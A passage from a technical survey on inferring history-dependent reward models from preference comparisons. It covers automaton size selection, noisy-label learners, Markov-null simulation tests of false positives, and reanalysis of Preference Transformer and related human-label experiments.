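Suppose the teacher in the example wrongly ranks "key, key" as equal to "key, treasure". REMAP sorts the sequences and rarely requests a comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones, so the other preferences are unlikely to contradict the mistake. The smallest Moore machine that reproduces all the answers now has five states instead of three, because it must recognize when an episode opens with "key, key". Eventually an equivalence query returns "key, key" with its true value of 0. The variable for that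 sequence already equals 1, so the solver finds no solution and REMAP fails.

Fitting a mistake can take more states when sequences are longer. A machine that has to be wrong about one particular sequence of 100 labels and right about all others needs about 100 extra states to follow that sequence to its end. With a limited set of comparisons, the search may find a way to fit the mistake with fewer extra states, but it still needs some.

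In the extreme case, a machine can give every observed history its own state. For 1,000 comparisons between 2,000 segments of 100 steps, all with different event sequences drawn from four event labels, this takes at most 189,365 states. The last step of each segment then has its own reward value, so the machine can give every segment any total and fit any set of labels that contains no preference cycle. If each segment appears in only one comparison, there can be no cycles, so a perfect fit is always possible and is no evidence that the machine has found the labeler's rule.

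A preference cycle arises when a labeler prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three totals satisfy all three preferences, so no automaton can fit them, and an exact search would try ever larger automata without success. Two opposite answers about the same pair have the same effect. Cycles are common if segments appear in several comparisons. For example, if three segments have equal totals and the labeler compares each pair once, the choices form a cycle a quarter of the time.

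Exact search on 1,000 coin-flip labels would almost certainly return a machine with more than 25 states, if it returned one at all, even though the labels contain no rule to learn. A machine with 25 states and four event labels has 100 next states to choose, which allows about 2^464 tables. By a standard count of how many ways a plane can divide a set of points, the 99 free reward values can reproduce at most about 2^463 label sets for a given table. All machines of this size together can therefore reproduce at most about 2^927 of the 2^1,000 possible label sets.

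### The price of an exception

The remedy is to allow the automaton to disagree with some comparisons and add a penalty for each disagreement. In a two-part code, the sender describes the automaton and then lists the comparisons where the labeler chose the segment to which the automaton gives the lower total reward. Each comparison has only two possible answers, so the receiver needs only its index to correct the automaton's prediction. Identifying one of 1,000 comparisons takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

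Describing a third state takes about 31 bits, and listing three errors as exceptions takes 30, so adding the third state shortens the message only if it removes at least four errors. Under the same code, the second state takes 28 bits and must remove at least three errors.

The four-error threshold is right only if the machine makes few errors. The order of the listed errors doesn't matter, so a longer list takes fewer bits per error. If the two-state machine gets 100 comparisons wrong, identifying them takes 464 bits, and removing one error saves only about 3 bits.

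| Errors of the two-state machine | Bits saved by removing one | Errors a third state must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 to 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 250 | 1.6 | 19 |

Human comparisons are more like the lower rows, so a builder who charges 10 bits for every exception would add states too readily.

Listing exceptions amounts to assuming that the labeler errs at a constant rate. At a rate of 10%, a wrong answer takes log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.2, more bits to encode than a right one, as in the table. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference depends on the gap between the two totals. Choosing the option with the lower total takes 7.2 more bits than choosing the other when the gap is 5, but only 0.14 more when the gap is 0.1. A count of errors treats these two mistakes as equally serious. A builder who uses the Bradley-Terry model should add its log loss to the length of the machine's description,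 as in the earlier description-length scores.

Counting exceptions in the message length also changes the search. The builder finds the best machine of each size and keeps the one with the shortest total message, rather than stopping at the first machine without errors. For machines with more than three states, the builder needs a heuristic search and can't be sure of finding the best one.

### Learners that allow for noisy events

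*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) uses a score of this kind. Its data are the event sequences that an agent's sensors report during episodes, and each episode's known outcome (goal reached, dead end or neither). The sensors make mistakes, and even one with 99% sensitivity and specificity can be unreliable when the event it detects is rare. In one example, only 2 of 108 cells have a coffee machine, so when such a sensor reports coffee, it is right 65% of the time.

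The learner draws several possible event sequences from these probabilities and turns each into an example with a penalty. If the same sequence is drawn more than once, its penalties add up. A logic-programming system then looks for the machine with the lowest score, which is the length of the machine's rules plus the penalties of the examples it fails to explain. In a small example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), a rule of length 2 explains two observations that have a penalty of 1 each. An empty program explains only one of them, but it is chosen because its score is 1 and the rule's score is 2.

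The user supplies a maximum set of states, though the learned machine may use fewer, and can also adjust the total penalty. A larger total makes the learner fit more examples and may produce a more complex machine. The number of states thus depends on a user setting, whereas in a two-part code the number of comparisons and errors determines the penalty for an exception.

In the 2024 experiments, agents with learned machines often did as well as agents with handwritten ones. The main exceptions were the noisiest setting of a task that involved fetching coffee and mail, and the two noisiest settings of a task that involved visiting four places in order. On the simplest task, with all three sensors noisy, runs did not finish within 24 hours when a reported event had a 50% chance of being real. Parać and colleagues give 75% as a soft limit for reliable use and leave machines with more than seven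 states to future work. The 2026 version extends the method to continuous environments and outperforms agents that rely on a recurrent network for memory.

This method can't be applied directly to comparisons because it assumes that events are uncertain and outcomes are certain. In the invented data sets, the events are certain but the labeler's choices are uncertain. The score would still work if each comparison were treated as an example, with the penalty for an exception as that example's penalty.

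### Learning the machine from behavior

Other methods infer a reward machine from how an expert acts. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) use demonstrations that pair each action with the event labels the expert had seen so far. They assume the expert makes mistakes but chooses actions with higher long-term value exponentially more often. This resembles the Bradley-Terry model, with actions in place of segments.

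Their program starts from a random machine with a given number of states, changes some transitions and rewards at random, and accepts or rejects the new machine according to its probability. Over time it accepts fewer changes that lower the probability. The prior gives each transition a 60% chance of staying in the same state and a 75% chance of giving no reward. In a three-state machine, a transition to a specific other state takes 2.3 bits and a transition to the same state takes 0.7, so the prior is similar to a code that lists only the exceptions.

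Topper and colleagues nevertheless fixed the number of states at its true value, which was 3, 3 and 4 in their three gridworlds. In all three, agents trained on the learned rewards earned at least as much as the expert (1.0 against 1.0, 0.68 against 0.55, and 2.0 against 1.37). But the machine learned for the first gridworld wrongly rewarded recharging while wet, which the expert had rarely done. The agent avoided this error only because the best route had no water, so good performance does not show that the machine is right.

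They call the fixed number of states a limitation and suggest reversible-jump sampling, which lets the number of parameters change during the search. To compare sizes, they would also need to treat the data differently, because their program raises the probability of the data to a small power (between 1/50 and 1/300 at the end of the search) but leaves the prior unchanged. The resulting scores therefore do not give the odds of a three-state machine against a four-state one.

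Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, search over machine sizes. They observe the exact probabilities with which an optimal agent chooses each action, for every environment state and every sequence of event labels up to some length, but not the rewards. If these probabilities differ in the same environment state after two label sequences, the machine must be in different states after those sequences. They use a SAT solver to look for a machine that separates all such pairs, starting with one state and adding more until it finds one.

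Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| × u² are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the maximum number of machine states. For a grid of 16 cells and a maximum of four machine states, that is 256 steps, but six steps were enough in their patrol task. The solver found six machines that differed only in the names of their states.

In another task, the true machine had four states. A robot that stacked blocks in the right order reached a state that gave a reward of 1 forever. If it passed through a forbidden arrangement, it ended in a state that gave no reward. Its actions in either state couldn't change its reward, so it acted at random in both. More than 1,000 four-state machines fitted its behavior, but so did a three-state machine, so the smallest machine that fitted was smaller than the true one even though the data contained no noise. Comparisons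 have the same limitation, since they can't reveal a memory that never changes the labeler's choices.

The method depends on exact probabilities, and Shehab and colleagues leave finite samples to future work. Probabilities estimated from limited demonstrations would differ slightly after almost any two histories. If the solver treated each difference as real, it would separate nearly all histories, and the number of states would grow with the noise, as it does with noisy comparisons. A builder would need a statistical test to decide which differences to treat as real.

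*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also drops the event labels. It infers both the machine and the grouping of environment states into events, using only the agent's states and action probabilities and an upper limit on the number of machine states. Because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length, the algorithm chooses which ones to examine. It keeps a sample of the machines that still fit and looks for pairs of histories that about half of them place in the same state and half in different states. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, that pair rules out about half of the machines.

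In the patrol task, 1,152 solutions fitted the histories of up to six steps. With 200 machines in the sample and 250 pairs examined per extra step, the active method narrowed these to the 36 renamings of the true solution by step 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. Choosing pairs at random still left 378 solutions on average. The active method needed 0.147 gigabytes of memory for the pairs it had to separate, while a search through all histories of nine steps needed 24.76 gigabytes.

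Choosing questions this way would suit comparisons, since a builder could show the labeler pairs of segments on which the remaining machines disagree. But ruling out machines permanently is risky if the labeler makes mistakes. Narrowing 1,152 solutions to 36 takes at least five questions, since each answer can at best halve the set. A labeler who errs 10% of the time answers all five correctly only 59% of the time, and any wrong answer would eliminate the true machine. The builder should instead multiply the weight of each machine that an answer contradicts by 0.1 and the weights of the others by 0.9. Each answer then gives at most 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so the same narrowing takes at least ten answers.

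## Testing the selection method on labels from a known Markov reward

None of the selection methods described so far has a known error rate on human comparisons. The chi-squared formulas work for short windows, but they don't cover choosing the best of 240 transition tables or an LSTM trained with early stopping. The builder can measure the error rate by having a program label the same pairs of segments using a reward without memory, then running the usual selection on those labels. Any memory the selection finds is false, because these labels, called a Markov null, don't depend on history.

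### The procedure

1. Fit a Markov reward to the human comparisons.
2. For each pair of segments, compute the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to segment A under this reward, and draw a label at random with that probability.
3. Run the whole selection on the new labels, with the same candidate sizes, folds, search and final rule, and record the size it picks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times with fresh random draws.
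5. Divide the number of runs that picked memory by the total number of runs.

The result is the false positive rate. To measure power, the builder draws the labels in step 2 from a reward that does depend on the past and again counts how often the method selects a model with memory.

Psychologists have used such tests for two decades. Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues proposed one version, parametric bootstrap cross-fitting, in *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap* (2004). Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call the general method model recovery and advise researchers to do it before trusting the winner of any model comparison.

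The simulated data have to use the same pairs as the human data, because the pairs determine what a larger model can fit. If "trap after treasure after key" occurs in only three human comparisons, it also occurs in only three simulated ones, and two segments that share 80 steps still share them. The builder has to draw the labels before adding any mirror images, so that both copies of a comparison agree. The builder also has to rerun the search for a transition table on every simulated data set, as in every fold of cross-validation.

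If the method's true rate of wrongly selecting memory is 5%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 1 percentage point with 500 runs and 2.2 points with 100. If the method selects memory in none of 500 runs, the true rate is probably below 0.6%.

The computing time depends on the search. Trying all 256 two-state tables in each of five folds and again in a final fit takes 1,536 logistic regressions per simulated data set. At ten milliseconds per regression, 500 data sets take about two hours. A single search through the 531,441 three-state tables takes an hour and a half at the same speed, so 500 searches would take a month on one processor. For LSTMs, trying five sizes with five folds and three training runs each takes 75 trainings per data set. A builder without enough computing time should simulate fewer data sets rather than try fewer sizes, because trying fewer sizes would test a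 different method from the one used on the human labels.

### What a Markov labeler produces by chance

In the invented data set whose labeler remembers one bit, the window k = 1 gained 15 nats over k = 0. If the reward were Markov, this gain would average about 6 nats with a standard deviation of 2.4, and only one or two of 500 simulated data sets would reach 15 nats.

For windows, a formula already gives the average gain, so they are a good test of the program. If the simulated gains for k = 1 don't average about 6 nats, the program has a bug, or the comparisons are too few or too collinear for the formula to hold.

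For the two-state machine, each simulated gain is the best over 240 transition tables. A single fixed table gains more than 4.7 nats in 5% of Markov data sets. Adding up the chances for all 240 tables shows that the best of them gains more than 11 nats in at most 5%. The threshold for a 5% false positive rate lies between these two values, but its exact value is hard to derive because it depends on how similar the tables' predictions are on these particular pairs. We instead estimate it by simulation, as the 25th largest of the 500 best gains.

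The two-state machine gained 25 nats in the invented data set, so it passes wherever the threshold lies. The third state, which AIC selected, is less certain because it gained 5 nats over the two-state machine. A Markov null can't test that gain, because the test must now show whether a two-state labeler would produce it. The builder has to simulate labels from the fitted two-state machine and count how often the search gains 5 nats or more from a third state.

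### Planting a memory

A method that never picks memory has a false positive rate of zero but also has no power, so a test needs to measure both. Cross-fitting does this by simulating data sets from each of two models, fitting both models to every data set, and recording the difference in fit. This produces one distribution of differences for each simulating model, and cross-fitting selects the model whose distribution makes the observed difference more likely.

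About 9 of the 15 nats gained by increasing the window from k = 0 to k = 1 are a real gain. Data sets with a memory of that strength would show gains averaging 15 nats, with a standard deviation of 4.9. A gain is more likely under this memory than under the Markov reward if it exceeds about 9.4 nats, and less likely if it is smaller.

| Rule for choosing k = 1 | Gain required (nats) | False positive rate | Power |
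|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-fitting | 9.4 | 9% | 88% |
| AIC | 12 | 2% | 71% |
| BIC | 41 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Here the two curves are known formulas and cross at one point. With simulated gains, the builder has to decide from two sets of numbers. Schultheis and Singhaniya (2015), in *Decision Criteria for Model Comparison Using the Parametric Bootstrap Cross-Fitting Method*, compared eight decision methods and recommend nearest neighbors as a good general choice. With this method, the builder looks at, say, the ten simulated gains closest to the observed one and picks the model that produced most of them.

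Reward values for the planted memory are harder to choose. Taking them from the fitted k = 1 table would overstate AIC's power, because the table's 15 values have also fitted some of the labeler's mistakes, which the simulation would treat as real preferences. Labels from that table would have a real gain of about 15 nats instead of 9, and AIC's power would seem to be 95% instead of 71%. Schultheis and Singhaniya instead use only values drawn at random from ranges fixed beforehand. They cite Schultheis and Naidu (2014), *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method*, for evidence that simulating from fitted values is worse for selecting models, and this overfitting may be part of the reason.

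Wilson and Collins seem to recommend the opposite. They want the simulated values to match the fitted ones as closely as possible, because models that are easy to tell apart at one noise level can be indistinguishable at another. A test of reward models can follow both recommendations by keeping the noise close to that of the human labels while varying the strength and form of the memory.

The strength matters a lot. The next table gives approximate power for the two-state machine against a Markov reward, assuming the true machine has a real gain of 23 nats per 1,000 comparisons (the observed 25, minus the 2 that four useless values would gain by chance). The false positive rates are upper limits. The calculation uses the chi-squared approximation for the one correct transition table, so power would probably be slightly higher in a simulation with the full search.

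| Comparisons | BIC: power | BIC: false positives | Two-part code: power | Two-part code: false positives | 11-nat threshold: power | 11-nat threshold: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 18% | 5% | 2% | 0.03% | 18% | 5% |
| 500 | 55% | 1.3% | 18% | 0.01% | 66% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.4% | 79% | 0.002% | 99% | 5% |

The two-part code almost never finds memory that isn't there, but with 500 comparisons it misses this labeler's memory four times in five. With 250 comparisons, none of the three rules is likely to detect it. If the key mattered half as much to the labeler, the real gain would fall to about a quarter of its size, and BIC's power with 1,000 comparisons would drop from 96% to about 7%. A builder should therefore plant memories of several strengths and report the weakest one that the method finds reliably.

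Automata are a convenient way to generate test labels with a known memory. *RLAF* (2025) uses one to generate preferences between segments, so that an agent can learn a task with several stages without human labels. One of its scoring rules assigns a value to each transition of the automaton, as a reward machine does, so the builder would know the correct Q. Another scores a segment by the number of subtasks completed and the distance to the next one. This rule would be a useful second test because people may well judge progress this way, and a reward machine that adds up rewards fits it less neatly.

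### How many findings of memory are false

The share of reported memories that are false depends on the method's false positive rate, its power and how common real memory is. Suppose 30% of data sets contain real memory, and the method has a power of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 data sets, 300 have memory and the method finds it in 180. It also reports memory in 140 of the other 700. So 140 of the 320 findings, or 44%, come from overfitting. If the false positive rate falls to 5%, the false findings drop to 35 out of 215, or 16%.

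| Data sets with real memory | Power | False positive rate | Memory findings that are false | "No memory" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 20% | 44% | 18% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 16% | 15% |
| 30% | 60% | 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 30% | 20% | 5% | 37% | 27% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 43% | 4% |

The fourth row is the one to worry about with human data. Cross-validation has 20% power with 500 comparisons when the real gain is 0.01 nats per comparison, and more than a third of the findings are then false, even with the test at the usual 5% level.

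Wilson and Collins make the same calculation for models of human choice. They simulated five kinds of player making 1,000 choices between two slot machines, then used BIC to infer which kind had produced each data set. The simplest player chooses at random, regardless of history, and the most complex uses both past winnings and its own past choices. BIC correctly identified the random player every time but the complex one only 30% of the time. If all five kinds are equally common, BIC is right 54% of the time when it selects the random player and 97% of the time when it selects the complex one. Selections in favor of memory were thus far more reliable than selections against it. The models became much easier to tell apart when Wilson and Collins made the simulated players less noisy.

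The share of data sets with real memory is the hardest number to get. In principle a builder with many data sets can estimate it. If a method finds memory in a share f of them, the share with real memory is

(f − false positive rate) / (power − false positive rate)

If the method finds memory in 4 of 12 data sets, with a power of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, the estimated share of data sets with memory is (4/12 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 52%, with a standard error of about 25 points. The power in this formula has to be the average over the memories people really have, which is unknown. For a single data set, it is more honest to report how much a finding of memory should change the odds of memory. At the same power and false positive rate, it multiplies them by 12, but with a false positive rate of 20% it multiplies them only by 3.

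### The null example of Early and colleagues

Early and colleagues first tried their models on small problems, one of which, Toggle Switch, needs no memory. Each step shows the position of a switch and a value, and the reward is the value if the switch is on and 0 otherwise. In Push Switch, a step shows only whether somebody pressed the switch, so the model has to remember the switch's position. In Dial, each step turns a dial up or down, and the reward is the dial's position times the value.

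Each task had 5,000 random sequences of 10 to 20 steps, labeled with their exact total rewards rather than with comparisons. The models were trained on 80% of the sequences, another 10% were used to decide when to stop training, and the last 10% were used to measure the error. The table gives the mean squared error in predicting a sequence's total reward, averaged over ten different splits.

| Model | Toggle Switch | Push Switch | Dial |
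|---|---|---|---|
| Markov network | 0.030 | 3.337 | 5.489 |
| LSTM that predicts the total from its last state | 0.008 | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| LSTM that predicts each reward and adds them up | 0.062 | 0.262 | 0.111 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.121 |

On Toggle Switch, an LSTM has the lowest error, so a builder who picked the model with the lowest average error would have wrongly concluded that the reward depends on history.

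The evidence for that LSTM is weak, though. The Markov network's average error is 0.030, with a standard error of 0.029. When the standard error over ten runs is about as large as the average, nearly all of the error comes from one run. The Markov network probably fell behind because of one poor training run, and the LSTM with the worst average shows the same pattern (0.062, with a standard error of 0.058). A builder comparing networks on labels from a known Markov reward should look at each run as well as the average.

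This example can't provide a false positive rate, because the ten runs are different splits of the same 5,000 sequences and so amount to one data set. It is also an easy null case, because the labels were exact totals and left no noise for a larger memory to fit. The test does show that two-number LSTMs lose little or nothing when memory is useless and labels are plentiful and exact, unlike a few hundred choices made by people.

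As a test of power, the other tasks are just as easy. On Push Switch, the Markov network's error was 24 times that of the best LSTM, and on Dial 49 times. The larger tasks gave the same verdict:

| Task | Error of the Markov network | Errors of the three LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 0.6 to 7.3 |
| Moving | 22.2 | 5.3 to 13.0 |
| Charger | 7.8 | 0.13 to 0.69 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.3 | 0.42 to 1.2 |

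Any sensible rule would choose memory in all of these cases, so they don't test whether a rule would detect a weak dependence on history from 500 comparisons, which carry far less information than totals.

Early and colleagues also checked whether the model recovered the right reward for each step, which counting verdicts doesn't measure. In Timer, each step in the treasure gives a reward of −1 until step 50 and +1 afterwards. The LSTM that predicts the total from its last state had an error of 3.2 on totals, against 130.8 for the Markov network, but its error on single rewards was 101.8, against 0.217 for the Markov network. The LSTM's step rewards are differences between successive predicted totals, and it was never trained to get those intermediate totals right. An agent trained on these rewards would have been misled, even though the model correctly detected memory. A planted simulation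 should therefore compare the fitted rewards with the planted ones, as well as comparing the sizes.

They added noise by swapping the totals of some sequences, up to half of them. In most cases, the LSTM with direct access to the current step remained the best predictor. On nearly every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before this LSTM did as badly as the Markov network did with clean labels. They say a program's labels differ from people's in form, number and noise. They tested only the noise, and describe experiments with human labels as a later step.

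### Nulls that mislead

A simulated false positive rate is reliable only if the simulated labeler behaves like the real ones, and step 1 of the procedure can make the simulated labeler too accurate. If the Markov reward has fitted some of the labelers' mistakes, its probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, and the labels drawn from it contain too few mistakes. Suppose two segments truly differ by 1 in reward, so people choose the better one 73% of the time, but the fitted reward puts the difference at 2, which gives 88% in the simulated labels. Even a perfect model's loss on such comparisons then falls from 0.58 to 0.37 nats. A large network overfits mainly by memorizing mistakes, so with fewer to memorize, its false positive rate would probably come out too low.

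A network with 69,889 parameters may fit rewards that are much too large, which makes the simulated labels less noisy than the human ones. A three-value table fitted to 1,000 comparisons hardly has this problem. Before drawing any labels, the builder can multiply all of the network's rewards by a single factor fitted on held-out human comparisons. To check the result, the builder can refit the Markov model to the simulated labels and compare its held-out loss with the loss on the human ones. If the loss is 0.50 on the simulated labels and 0.61 on the human ones, the simulated labels aren't noisy enough. A slightly higher loss on the simulated labels is harmless and even expected if the labelers use memory, because a Markov null treats everything it can't explain as noise.

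The least noisy test labels come from a scripted teacher that always prefers the segment with the higher total reward. If the teacher's reward is Markov, a Markov table can fit every label, and its loss goes to zero as the table's rewards are scaled up. Adding memory can't improve on that, so any method that compares losses will have a false positive rate near zero, however badly it would do on human labels. Such teachers are common, and the main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use one.

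Other recent work draws noisy labels to benchmark methods of learning rewards. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) starts from a known reward and samples choices between pairs of actions from a Bradley-Terry model. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) does the same for segments of 10 or 32 steps. It multiplies the difference in average reward per step by 5, so a difference of 1 leads to the better segment being chosen 99.3% of the time. The paper also tests labels drawn with a factor of 0.01, which makes them nearly coin flips, while the model still assumes 5. With comparisons as the only feedback, the agents' scores on three gridworlds fell from 59 to 47, from 80 to 20 and from 78 to 43, where 0 is a random agent and 100 is close to the best possible. Most of this loss was probably unavoidable, since such random labels contain almost no information. Still, it suggests that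 results on simulated labels can depend strongly on the noise level, which the builder has to estimate. Running the null at two or three noise levels around the estimate shows whether the false positive rate changes.

People may also judge something other than the total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that labels simulated from a segment's total reward don't match human judgments. It cites evidence that people's choices more closely follow regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best possible. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers labeled segments with the total reward displayed above each animation. In one kind of comparison, most still preferred the segment with the lower total, because a segment that scores well can look clumsy.

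If people compare segments by regret, that is a good reason to fit the null to their comparisons instead of using the task's official reward. Regret doesn't necessarily require memory. In a deterministic environment, a segment's regret is a sum of terms that each depend only on one step's state and action, so a Markov reward fitted to people's choices can represent it. A null based on the official reward would simulate a labeler with different preferences, and the false positive rate measured on that labeler may not apply to the human labelers.

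A single reward fitted to everyone's choices may also fail to describe any actual person, and it turns disagreements between people into random noise. Real disagreements are systematic, and a model with memory may be able to exploit them, so testing on labels generated from the pooled reward can make the selection method look safer than it is. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* notes that crowd-sourced labels may mix several distinct preferences, which its algorithms may not capture well because they are designed for a single annotator.

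*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) has a better null model. Its scripted labeler simulates several users who weight the same features of behavior differently, and the labels include simulated mistakes. A builder could do the same by fitting one reward for everyone plus a correction for each person, with a penalty that keeps the corrections small. Without the penalty, three free values per person would mostly fit noise at 50 comparisons each, and the simulated people would differ more than the real ones do.

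The procedure also draws every label independently, but people are more consistent. Somebody who dislikes the way the robot stumbles in one clip will probably mark it down in every comparison where it appears. A network that reads the whole history can learn to recognize the clip, which is the same leak as with overlapping segments, and a null with independent labels doesn't reproduce it. The builder can reproduce it by giving each segment a random bonus or penalty that stays fixed across all its comparisons within a simulated data set. If people judged some segments several times, the builder can estimate the size of these adjustments. Otherwise, the builder can try a few sizes and report the highest false positive rate.

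## What human comparison data show about memory

Several research groups have trained reward models with and without memory on the same human comparisons. Two also trained the models on labels from a scripted teacher with a Markov reward, which is a rough version of the null test. If a network with memory beats a Markov network on the scripted labels too, its advantage on those labels can't come from memory in the labels.

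The evidence is indirect because all of these groups trained agents on the fitted rewards and compared the agents' scores, and none reported how well each model predicts choices it was not fitted to.

### Preference Transformer on human and scripted labels

The first experiment, published in 2023, introduced Preference Transformer. In this model, Kim and colleagues compute a segment's score in four steps:

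1. The network turns each state and each action into a vector of 256 numbers and adds its position in the segment.
2. An attention layer, which computes a learned weighted average over steps, combines every step with the steps before it.
3. A second attention layer turns the result for each step into a reward. It also compares all the steps of the segment with one another to give each reward a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
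4. The weighted average of the rewards takes the place of the total reward in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Preference Transformer differs from the ordinary Markov model in that its rewards can depend on earlier steps and its weights can vary between steps. The weights are used only while the model learns from comparisons. When an agent trains on the reward, the network takes the last 100 steps as input and outputs the latest step's reward without its weight.

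Kim and colleagues compared the transformer with a Markov network and with an LSTM, which has memory but counts every step equally. They labeled the comparisons themselves, following written rules. For example, an unsteady landing by the hopping robot counted against a segment even if the robot had traveled farther. The tasks fall into three groups of four. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal, with 100 comparisons for each medium maze and 1,000 for each large one. The locomotion tasks use a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, and in the manipulation tasks a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can. Each task in these two groups has 100 or 500 comparisons.

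The agents learned from fixed recordings of behavior using implicit Q-learning (IQL), with rewards from the fitted model. A score of 0 matches a random agent and 100 matches an expert, except in the manipulation tasks, where the score is the percentage of successes. Each number below is an average over 8 training runs per task.

| Tasks | Labels | Markov network | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer's lead over Markov |
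|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 29.2 |
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 23.7 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 21.3 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 0.5 |
| Manipulation | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 1.9 |
| Manipulation | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 0.3 |

On AntMaze, the transformer leads by almost as much when the labels come from a Markov reward as when they come from humans, so its lead with human labels is not strong evidence that people's choices depend on the past. Kim and colleagues expect that the transformer uses the history to produce a better-shaped reward, one that guides the agent at every step instead of only at the goal. In their plots, the learned reward rises as the robot approaches the goal and falls when it tips over. If they are right, memory can help the agent even when the labeler's choices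 don't depend on the past.

The excess lead, which is the lead with human labels minus the lead with scripted labels, might reflect the labelers. It is 5.5 points for AntMaze (standard error about 3.2), 20.8 for locomotion (about 6.3) and 1.5 for manipulation (about 2.2). The standard errors are based on the spread between runs, and only the locomotion figure is clearly above zero.

That figure depends on the two hopper tasks. In medium-expert, where half of the recordings come from an expert agent, the transformer was 11 points ahead with human labels and 41 points behind with scripted ones. Most of that task's excess lead comes from the transformer's poor result on scripted labels, where its scores varied widely (mean 39.1, standard deviation 29.3). In medium-replay, the Markov network scored only 11.6 with human labels, compared with 62.8 with scripted ones.

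The LSTM is a cleaner test of memory than the transformer because it doesn't weight the steps. Its excess lead over the Markov network was −8.5 points for AntMaze, 2.6 for locomotion and −0.2 for manipulation. If memory in the labels explained the transformer's results, the LSTM should have benefited too, unless it was too hard to train on so few comparisons.

A rule of choosing memory whenever the transformer's agent outscored the Markov network's would select it in 10 of the 12 tasks with human labels and in at least 8 of the 12 with scripted labels. The scripted labels don't depend on history, so all of the choices based on them would be wrong. In one medium maze, the transformer's agent led by 64 points on scripted labels.

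Kim and colleagues found that the scripted teacher often disagreed with their own choices, and they warn that tests on scripted labels can mislead. In one AntMaze pair, the teacher preferred the robot closer to the goal, while the person preferred the other because the first had flipped over. This shows that people care about things the task reward leaves out, but it is not evidence of memory. The state includes the robot's body orientation, so a Markov reward can penalize being upside down.

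Their best evidence for memory comes from a task they chose because it seemed to require memory. They trained the hopper to do a double backflip in a single jump, using 300 human comparisons and a larger transformer. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned, and the agent trained with a Markov reward failed to learn the double backflip. They report no scores or scripted control, so the result shows only that memory can matter when labelers judge something that unfolds over many steps.

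Kim and colleagues also tried giving the agent some memory, which it should have if its reward depends on the past, by adding the previous step's predicted reward to its input. With the transformer reward model, the agent's average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 in locomotion. They attribute the drop to the learning algorithm's settings, which its designers had tuned for Markov rewards. The agent also received only one extra number, while the reward model reads 100 steps.

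### The same labels with a better Markov network

Also in 2023, Hejna and Sadigh trained their own Markov network on the same human comparisons and used the same learning algorithm. They tuned the reward training carefully and sampled shorter sub-sections of the segments. They ran each task 5 times and took the transformer's scores from the original paper.

| Tasks | Markov network, original | Markov network, retuned | Transformer, original |
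|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.6 | 70.2 | 84.5 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 57.8 | 103.0 | 69.0 |
| Walker medium-replay | 72.1 | 68.8 | 71.3 |
| Walker medium-expert | 108.3 | 109.1 | 110.1 |
| Locomotion average | 62.4 | 87.8 | 83.7 |
| Manipulation average | 72.8 | 79.7 | 74.7 |

The transformer originally led by 21 points in locomotion but now trails the Markov network by 4, with a standard error of about 5, so the two are tied. In manipulation, the Markov network leads by 5 points, about three standard errors. Since the labels are the same, most of the original locomotion lead must have come from a poorly trained Markov network. Even if the labels depend on history, a model didn't need memory to reach the transformer's scores.

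Tuning probably helped more than the extra samples. Hejna and Sadigh tested the extra samples separately on their own method, which has no reward network. On hopper medium-replay, the extra samples raised the score by only 3 points, from 70.5 to 73.6, whereas the Markov network gained 59 points from the two changes together.

The comparison now favors the Markov network, because the transformer didn't get the same extra tuning. It also doesn't settle the locomotion excess lead, because Hejna and Sadigh didn't train the retuned network on the scripted labels. Their main results don't include AntMaze, where the transformer's lead was largest.

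The retuned scores also leave little room for improvement. Agents that Kim and colleagues trained on the true task reward averaged 84.4 in locomotion and 78.6 in manipulation, slightly below the retuned Markov network's averages. On walker medium-expert, all three networks in the table score between 108 and 110. A more accurate model of the labelers could hardly raise such scores, so they can't show whether memory improves accuracy.

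### Uni-RLHF and its three learning algorithms

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected a much larger set of comparisons. About 100 paid workers without experience in robotics or reinforcement learning labeled 2,000 pairs per task. In the locomotion and AntMaze tasks, each segment had 200 steps. The workers saw five examples with an expert's explanations, and the researchers discarded labels from workers who did poorly on a small set that experts had also labeled. On one driving task, these measures raised the workers' agreement with experts to 98%.

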